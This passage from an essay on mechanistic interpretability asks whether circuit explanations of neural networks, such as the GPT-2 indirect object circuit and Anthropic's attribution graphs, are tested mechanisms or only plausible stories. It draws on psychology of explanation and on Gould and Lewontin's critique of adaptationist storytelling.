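# Plausible stories and tested mechanisms in neural network circuit explanations

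## What a circuit explanation claims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter a neural network's internal parts to learn how it produces its outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the computation the network learns. Researchers try to recover that computation afterwards, and one common result is a circuit explanation, which picks out a small part of the network and states what that part computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

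The hypotheses have to make sense to the people who want the explanation. That requirement may lead researchers to favour attractive accounts over well-supported ones. Evolutionary biologists have argued since 1979 about a similar danger in explaining what organisms' traits are for. How serious the danger is for circuit explanations depends on what they contain and how researchers check them.

### Transformers, features and circuits

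A transformer language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. This score is the token's logit. At each position in the text the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

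h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ is the initial encoding of the token, and the other terms are the contributions of attention heads (Attn) and of neurons, which sit in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position so far, and converts the closeness of each match into a weight, called attention. It then adds a mixture of values from the most heavily weighted positions to the current position. Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it copies. Neurons transform the information at one position at a time.

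Because the contributions are added together, researchers can measure or remove each one separately. They also look for features, which are properties of the input or the computation that a pattern of activity represents, such as "this word is a name". A feature often corresponds to a direction in the residual stream rather than to a single neuron, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that "mechanistic" in its strict sense requires a causal claim, so a list of activity that merely accompanies a behaviour does not qualify.

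### The indirect object circuit

A standard example of a circuit explanation comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice.

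"Interpretability in the Wild" tests GPT-2 small on sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It scores the model by logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

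A simple procedure would do this job. Find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups, carry out this procedure:

- At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and pass on where it stands. Two previous token heads and four induction heads supply the same information by another route.
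- At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this information and alter the queries of the heads that come next, so that those heads attend less to "John".
- Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.

Two negative name mover heads work against the answer by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. The last eight are backup name mover heads, which take over the copying when the main three are disabled.

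### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three different names. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the grammar, but removes information about which names appeared in the original sentence and which one was repeated.

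Activation patching copies a component's activity from one input into the network's run on another. If M is a score such as the logit difference, the effect of patching a set of components S on an input x is

M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activity of S replaced)

Wang and colleagues used patching to test what information the four S-inhibition heads carry. The heads might carry the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or the position of its first mention ("avoid the fourth word"). The researchers built sentences in which one signal stayed the same while the other was random or reversed, and patched the heads' output from those sentences into the original run. The logit difference was about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where +1 stands for an intact signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a random name. With both signals reversed, the logit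 difference fell to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before patching.

A variant, path patching, swaps the activity along only one route through the network. When the researchers patched only the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries, the name movers shifted their attention towards the first "John". They found most of the circuit by working backwards from the output in this way.

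### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking the finished circuit. Let M now stand for the whole model and C for the circuit. For a given set of heads, let F be the average logit difference after mean ablation of every head outside that set. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K.

Faithfulness requires that |F(M) − F(C)| be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller circuit of thirteen heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model.

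Completeness tests whether such a circuit leaves anything out. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. GPT-2 Small has similar redundancy. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other components made up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Completeness therefore requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model perform about equally well when K is removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or removed one group at a time. It failed when they searched for the most damaging K, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in that search.

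The minimality criterion is meant to exclude unnecessary heads. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. For example, the circuit scores 1.90 with two of the three duplicate token heads removed, and 0.60 with the third removed as well. But the researchers may choose a different K for each head, and they accepted any effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Two of the backup heads barely meet that threshold, moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

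All three scores depend on choices of method. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the same 26 heads and recovered 96% of the model's performance with mean ablation, but 64% when the replacement activity came from individual sentences. The size of the circuit also depends on what is being tested. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked for the smallest set of heads whose activity at the last token, when patched in from another sentence, makes the model give that sentence's answer. They found one among just 14 candidate heads. Such a set can leave out the heads that detect the repetition, because those heads act earlier in the sentence, where this test changes nothing. Statistical tests are also needed to check whether a random set of heads would score as well.

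### Plausible is not the same as faithful

"Faithfulness" also has a broader meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they think the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, may mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

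They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong on some inputs.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the indirect object circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description is fluent and mostly right, but in it the S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" the logit of the subject's name. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads instead change where the name movers attend, which in turn changes the logits. Both versions make sense, and a reader could not tell from the wording that GPT-5's is doubtful. Researchers needed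 path patching to choose between them.

A good score on the narrow criterion does not guarantee faithfulness in the broad sense either. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against tests that rely on the correct answers, as the logit difference does, because an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Zhang and colleagues found that, under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 Small on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Such errors make up under 1% of sentences in their main test set, so they barely affect an average. Still, a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes is a better account of how to do the task than of how this model does it. Adding back 63 combinations of head and position raised the agreement on errors to 75.1%, with almost no loss elsewhere.

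There is no direct measure of faithfulness in the broad sense. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this "an open validation problem".

### Four claims in one sentence

Summaries of circuits tend to combine several claims. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the S-inhibition heads as "responsible for suppressing the wrong one [name]". It is easy to restate this as "these heads exist to suppress the repeated name", which makes four claims but reads as a single statement.

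"These heads" is a location claim, meaning that the behaviour happens in these components. Path patching from every head to the name movers' queries supports the claim, because it found four heads with a significant effect. But Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLP blocks running throughout. If all the MLP blocks after the first are removed, the model cannot do the task at all.

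"Suppress" is an effect claim, meaning that altering these components changes the behaviour in a stated way. It is the best supported of the four claims. Removing all four heads takes the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24, and patching them sends the name movers' attention back to "John". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that an ablation result holds for the chosen ablation on the prompts tested and is "not yet a unique localisation", so evidence for an effect does not by itself show where the behaviour is located.

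The phrase "the repeated name" is a computation claim, meaning a claim about what the components represent or what algorithm they carry out. This claim is mostly wrong, because according to the patching results, the heads' output depends more than twice as much on where the name first occurred as on which name it was. Measuring effects alone would not have revealed this, and it can mislead in a worse way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) constructs an example in which an intervention succeeds through a part of the network that is dormant in normal operation, so its success reveals nothing about the normal computation.

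"Exist to" implies an origin claim, that training produced or kept these heads because of what they do. None of the experiments bears on this claim, because they all used a model that was already trained. Wang and colleagues only "speculate" that the negative name movers help the model to hedge, and "hypothesize" that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches parts of the network off at random. They also found that most of the name movers, of all three types, help to predict or suppress the next token in repeated strings of random tokens. If a head has several uses, training might have kept it for any of them.

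### Tests that an explanation could fail

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable, meaning its predictions could turn out wrong. This is a good criterion for distinguishing a plausible story about a circuit from a tested mechanism, which has passed a test it could have failed. Agreement with the observations that suggested the story is much weaker evidence. For example, Wang and colleagues named several groups of heads after seeing what those heads attend to, so the names were bound to fit.

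The researchers also tested a prediction that could have failed. If the model tells the two names apart by detecting repetition, then repeating the correct name as well should make it less accurate. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, which controls for the added length, the figure was 0.4%. This result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. It is weaker evidence for the details of the circuit, because the researchers grant that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

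Failed predictions are also useful. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) explain how models of three to four billion parameters learn made-up labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. Their account includes a formula for how much attention certain heads pay to the examples that match a new sentence. They fitted it on prompts with twelve examples, and it correctly predicted the attention on prompts with one example per label, which they had not used for fitting. It failed on longer prompts. They investigated and found that each head has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching examples, so adding more examples only divides it further.

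## Where the demand for sense enters, and what it does

Researchers usually make falsifiable predictions late in a circuit study, after they have chosen a behaviour, picked prompts, divided the network into parts and named those parts. At most of these steps, they keep what makes sense to them. They have little choice, because even for a short prompt, a full graph of how a model's features affect one another can have millions of connections, far more than anyone can read.

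Anthropic's attribution graphs are a good case to follow from start to finish because the researchers recorded most of their choices. An attribution graph diagrams the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

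### From a prompt to a published diagram

One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised it from a similar sentence.

To find out, the researchers first need parts that a person can name. Single neurons seldom qualify, so the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks using features of which only a few are active at a time. The training balances two goals:

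loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The penalty is there largely because a sparse set of features is easier for people to interpret, but it reduces accuracy. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer test model, replacing the MLP blocks with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. When the researchers study a single prompt, they correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and by copying the attention patterns from the original model. This makes the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ from those of the original model.

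The cross-layer design also makes the graphs shorter. The average path from input to output has 2.3 steps, against 3.7 when each layer has its own transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapses into the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other in the longer one. If the original model does work that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

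The choice of prompts matters more. Because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them, it explains little when the computation of interest happens in attention. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. For a request to write password-stealing software in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the request is an error node. Ameisen and colleagues focused on cases where this was not much of a problem. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to determine precisely. Their published examples all come from these successes, and they call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample".

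Next, a pruning algorithm adds up each node's influence on the output along every path and drops the weakest nodes and connections. Whether a node makes sense doesn't affect its ranking, but the cut-off depends on how much a person can take in. The default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues list graphs at several settings with their completeness scores. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. The largest graph has 236 nodes and scores 0.87, the default has 55 and scores 0.70, and the smallest has 27 and scores 0.58.

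A researcher now reads passages of text on which each remaining feature is active, labels the feature, and groups related features into a box. The Texas features in the Dallas graph include one that responds to Texan law and government, although the question has nothing to do with law. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the box for the player's name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. Such groupings are defensible, because a feature may contribute to an answer through only one of the things it responds to. But the researcher decides which one counts, already knowing the prompt and the answer. Automatic grouping did not produce all the boxes that the researchers' claims required. The researchers did not measure how coherent their own boxes were, and left readers to judge.

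The diagram most readers see is simpler still. It leaves out parts that the researchers call "boring", such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic, even when the model needs them. The researchers scored the completeness of the pruned graphs but deliberately did not score these final diagrams, so the loss from the last and most selective step is unmeasured.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the diagram with interventions. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step represents the state, since the swap could easily have produced nonsense. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and they report both routes.

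The researchers fixed their labels and boxes before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not rename a feature to suit a result. They could still choose where to intervene, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They mostly checked the direction of a change rather than its size. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check that needed no labels. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers after it. This is a problem for stories with many steps, because they depend on long-range effects.

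Researchers do sometimes give up the story they expected. Lindsey and colleagues assumed that the model picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of a line. In a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they instead found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The evidence clearly overturned their first guess, but they replaced it with another story that people find easy to follow, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say that many of their results surprised them, and acknowledge that they neither registered their hypotheses in advance nor made blind comparisons.

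### Sensible readings that failed a check

Labelling is an especially risky step, because labels usually come from the inputs that activate a component most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading such labels can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a 2018 Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number in the final layer as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident account of the neuron, but each dataset would have led to a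 different account.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any patterns, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) but for only 4 of 29 random sets (14%), so the patterns were not simply imagined. However, they also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. A visible pattern was therefore no sign that a neuron was a special unit of meaning.

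Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a topic. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and share a different topic. Some directions did track the same thing across datasets, so the researchers recommend testing a label on several datasets rather than giving up on labels.

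Later researchers followed the advice, at least in part. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, and draws each set of top examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper argues that this makes a consistent pattern more meaningful, but grants that the illusion could still arise if a neuron were most active only in one kind of text. Anthropic's researchers used several public datasets and also looked at examples of weak and medium activity.

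Varied examples are not always enough to label a feature correctly. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model adds two-digit numbers, they could check their labels by running all 10,000 possible problems and plotting exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling from text alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was really for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit the text, but the first describes part of the answer and the second describes a step towards it. Few behaviours allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect worse mistakes with vaguer subjects, such as the many shades of refusal.

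The same experiments show how easily an explanation that fits one result can mislead. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By that reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the first result.

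A reading can also be accurate about what activates a neuron and wrong about how much that matters. Some neurons in image classifiers respond far more to one class of picture, such as cats, than to any other, and it seems natural to assume that the network recognises cats by means of them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured this class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

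where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. They then trained networks with an extra term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing it raised accuracy by over 2%. Forcing selectivity up made networks worse. So networks can classify images well without selective neurons, although a network trained in the ordinary way may still use the ones it has.

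### What people find satisfying

Psychologists have studied which explanations people accept and why. Their experiments do not involve neural networks, but three of the preferences they measured have close counterparts in circuit research.

People like explanations that give a purpose. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Kelemen and colleagues (2013) asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, either at speed or with no time limit. Some of the explanations wrongly gave natural phenomena a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists, undergraduates and members of the public all accepted more of these under time pressure, though they stayed accurate on the control items. The scientists accepted fewer overall than the other two groups, but in a second study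 they did no better than humanities scholars. This suggests that long education helps and that scientific training adds nothing further.

The experiment's relevance to circuits is limited in one way. Explaining a rock or a river by its purpose is wrong, but training adjusts a network's parts according to their effects, so an attention head could exist to suppress a name. The experiment suggests only that such an explanation will tend to seem true before anyone has checked it.

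People also like explanations with few causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease would account for both, or two diseases could account for one each. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% preferred the single disease. In a second experiment, 144 students learned how common each disease was, and the numbers varied so that the single disease was anything from 15 times as likely as the pair to a tenth as likely. The students did respond to the numbers. Their choices as a group fitted a simple rule:

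odds of choosing one disease = 4 × (probability of one disease / probability of both others)

The pair therefore had to be about four times as likely before the students split evenly. Even when it was ten times as likely, more than a third of them still chose the single disease. Bad arithmetic does not seem to explain this, because 69% of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same calculation.

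People don't always prefer simple explanations. Lombrozo could overcome this preference by making it unmistakable that the complex explanation was more probable. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested 544 adults and found that the preference was strong when the two effects were independent, weaker when there was one effect, and reversed under a third causal arrangement. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews other studies, which found that people like longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label. The finding about labels may matter more for circuits, because naming components is a large part of explaining a circuit.

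The third preference is for irrelevant neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings followed by good explanations or by bad ones that only restated the finding. Some versions added an irrelevant remark about brain scans. The remark raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the remark (summarised in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*). A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants confirmed a mild effect among laypeople.

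The replications by Väth and colleagues had mixed results. In a classroom experiment that ran from 2008 to 2022, 887 students each rated one explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience barely raised the rating of the bad explanation, from −0.04 to 0.07, and lowered the rating of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28. In an online study with 430 participants, the irrelevant information raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

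A circuit explanation can have the same fault as the bad explanations in these studies. For example, "The model refuses because its refusal features are active" restates the behaviour and adds a location. Researchers who work with such features every day may notice that this explains nothing. Journalists, officials and company managers also rely on these accounts, but they are in the same position as the novices in the studies.

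No study seems to have directly measured how the demand for sense affects circuit research. The psychological experiments used short written explanations of other subjects, and the failures with BERT and with addition show that sensible labels can be wrong, but not how often published labels are wrong. Researchers could make a first measurement with the label-free check on attribution graphs, by comparing how well the graphs predict the effects of ablation on the satisfying quarter of prompts and on the rest. If the graphs predicted these effects equally well in both groups, whether researchers found a graph satisfying would be little guide to its accuracy.

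### The case for demanding sense

Dropping the demand for sense would defeat the purpose of the work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. A complete list of a network's weights is accurate and lets anyone reproduce every output, but nobody can grasp it. The paper also holds that explaining involves compressing observations, but that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately a human project" because its results are useful only if people can understand and trust them.

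A researcher can meet the demand for sense only if people can understand the network's mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises beyond its training data, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The evidence from attribution graphs is mixed. The account of addition, with one route for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum, is easy to follow and unlike the method that schools teach, so the researchers did not just impose a familiar procedure. Yet they concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Three-quarters of prompts had no satisfying account, which may be due to the method's known gaps, or some of the mechanisms may be ones that nobody could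 follow. Where the conjecture fails, a researcher who insists on an explanation that makes sense will have to report either nothing or something false.

A stronger defence is that an explanation's making sense is evidence that it is true. Complicated hypotheses can fit accidents in the data that produced them and fail on new data, so a simple hypothesis that fits equally well deserves more confidence. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity and the ability to unify separate observations among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They also distinguish these properties from the ones scientists happen to value, which may be different.

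That distinction matters because simplicity has several meanings. It can refer to the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. The published diagrams are simple by the first measure, but a single box labelled "Texas" may stand for many features whose full description would take pages. The argument from overfitting supports explanations that remain simple once the contents of the boxes are counted, much more than it supports diagrams that are simple because a researcher drew them that way.

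### How much seeming sensible is worth

Suppose that one in ten of the stories researchers think of about a circuit is true. Suppose also that true stories seem sensible 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. These figures are invented, but they give sense some value as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a story that seems sensible is true with probability

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

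So seeming sensible raises the probability that a story is true only from 0.10 to 0.14, because false stories often seem sensible too. The gain would have been even smaller for BERT, where annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. Finding a pattern therefore added nothing to the case that a neuron was a natural unit.

Even the small gain depends on how the researchers arrived at the story. They might keep one underlying claim and change the examples, labels or grouping until a version seems sensible. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one sensible version in n attempts is 1 − 0.1ⁿ for a true claim and 1 − 0.4ⁿ for a false one. Both soon approach 1. Success within two attempts raises the probability of the claim only to 0.116, and success within three only to 0.106. With no limit on attempts, the probability stays at 0.10, because the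 researchers were bound to succeed whether or not the claim was true.

If they instead drop each failed story and think of an unrelated one, the story they end with still has a 0.14 probability of being true, so six out of seven such stories will be false. They will also reach it in fewer than two attempts on average. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that evolutionary biologists worked in much this way, replacing one failed story with another and accepting plausibility as enough.

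A demanding test does far more. Suppose that 95% of true stories pass it and only 5% of false ones do. For a story that already seems sensible, the probability after passing is

(0.95 × 0.143) / (0.95 × 0.143 + 0.05 × 0.857) ≈ 0.76

A story that passed the test without first seeming sensible would start at 0.10 and reach 0.68, so nearly all of the support comes from the test.

Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If researchers run this one at ten layers and count only the best result, a false story passes about 40% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent, and the 0.76 falls to 0.29. Results at neighbouring layers are not independent, so choosing the layer with the largest effect, as Anthropic's researchers often did, should weaken the test less than that. To find out how much less, researchers would have to run the same search on stories they already know are false.

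## Biology's case against plausible stories, and the replies

Natural selection favours inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it evolved because of what it does, as eyes evolved because they allow animals to see. Most cases are less obvious, and people can think of a use for almost any trait. The biologist George Williams warned in 1966 that adaptation is a "special and onerous concept" to use only when necessary, as *The Elephant and the Spandrel* recalls. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, complained that their colleagues used it almost everywhere and often stopped investigating once they had a plausible story.

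### The spandrels of San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice stands on four rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space beneath the dome. Mosaicists filled each of the four spaces with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water from a pitcher, who represents one of the four biblical rivers. A dome on four arches leaves these triangles whether or not anyone wants to decorate them, but the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the triangles to hold them. The mosaicists also divided the design on the round dome into quarters to match the four triangles.

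Gould and Lewontin called these triangles spandrels, and biologists now use the word for any feature that is a by-product of something else. Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, recalled that nobody disputed the example, because a building threatened no one's view of organisms. The other half of the paper's title refers to Dr Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

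The paper describes an "adaptationist programme" that divides an organism into traits and then explains each one as the best design for its job. The division into traits can be wrong before anyone proposes an explanation. Nautilus reports suggestions that the human chin supports the jaw in chewing or advertises maturity to mates. Gould and Lewontin regard the chin as the result of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, so it may not be a separate trait with its own purpose.

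If a part is badly designed, the adaptationist explains the flaw as a trade-off that allows a better design elsewhere, and so counts it as further evidence of good design. Circuit researchers can reason the same way, as Wang and colleagues did when they speculated that the heads working against the right answer help the model to hedge.

### Four habits that protect a story

Gould and Lewontin identify four habits of argument that keep the programme from failing. The simplest is to replace a failed story with another of the same kind. Biologists once thought the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles. They explained horns and antlers first as weapons against predators, then as symbols in the competition between males of the same species. Gould and Lewontin grant that the newer explanations may all be right, but object that when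 one purpose failed, biologists looked for another without asking whether the part had a purpose at all.

A biologist whose adaptive explanation fails, and who can't think of another, may assume that one exists. Two researchers expected the amount of genetic variation in deep-sea animals to depend on how stable the environment was. They found no relationship and concluded that different groups of animals had different adaptive strategies.

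Another habit is to blame ignorance of how the animal lives. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, believed that every detail of colour and form in land snails was useful. When two kinds differed but seemed to live in the same conditions, he supposed that tiny differences in sunshine, wind or vegetation mattered to them.

The fourth habit is to consider only what a part does now. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help it get up from the ground. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists need to explain why the legs shrank. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the shrinkage was a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Researchers can test that idea by measuring how the sizes of body parts change together.

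The philosopher Ron Amundson points out that the paper criticizes what happens after an adaptive story fails. Another adaptive story takes its place, so nobody ever tests the underlying belief that the trait is an adaptation of some kind. The paper does not claim that individual stories are untestable.

### The bluebirds and the fingerprints

The paper's most detailed case is a 1976 experiment by the zoologist David Barash on mountain bluebirds. While the male was away looking for food, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest. He did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice after. Each time, he counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the stuffed bird and to the female.

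At the first showing, the males were very aggressive towards the stuffed bird and somewhat less so towards their mates. Over the next two showings, their aggression towards the bird fell steadily, and their aggression towards their mates fell almost to zero. Barash explained this as a defence against infidelity. Before there are eggs, a rival might father the young, so a male gains by attacking the rival and perhaps by driving off an unfaithful mate and finding another. Once the eggs are laid, that danger has passed. Barash noted that the results were consistent with evolutionary theory and did no further tests.

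Gould and Lewontin suggested instead that the males had learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash had used the same nests each time, so every male that saw the model after the eggs were laid had already seen it before they were laid. Both explanations predict that aggression will fall, so the fall doesn't favor either. The experiment lacked a control in which males saw the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. Those males should be fairly calm if the infidelity story is right, but as aggressive as Barash's males were at the first showing if his males had just got used to the model.

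In 1978, Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's result but could not. After inspecting the model, the males never approached their mates aggressively at any stage of nesting. Females attacked the stuffed female more than males attacked the stuffed male.

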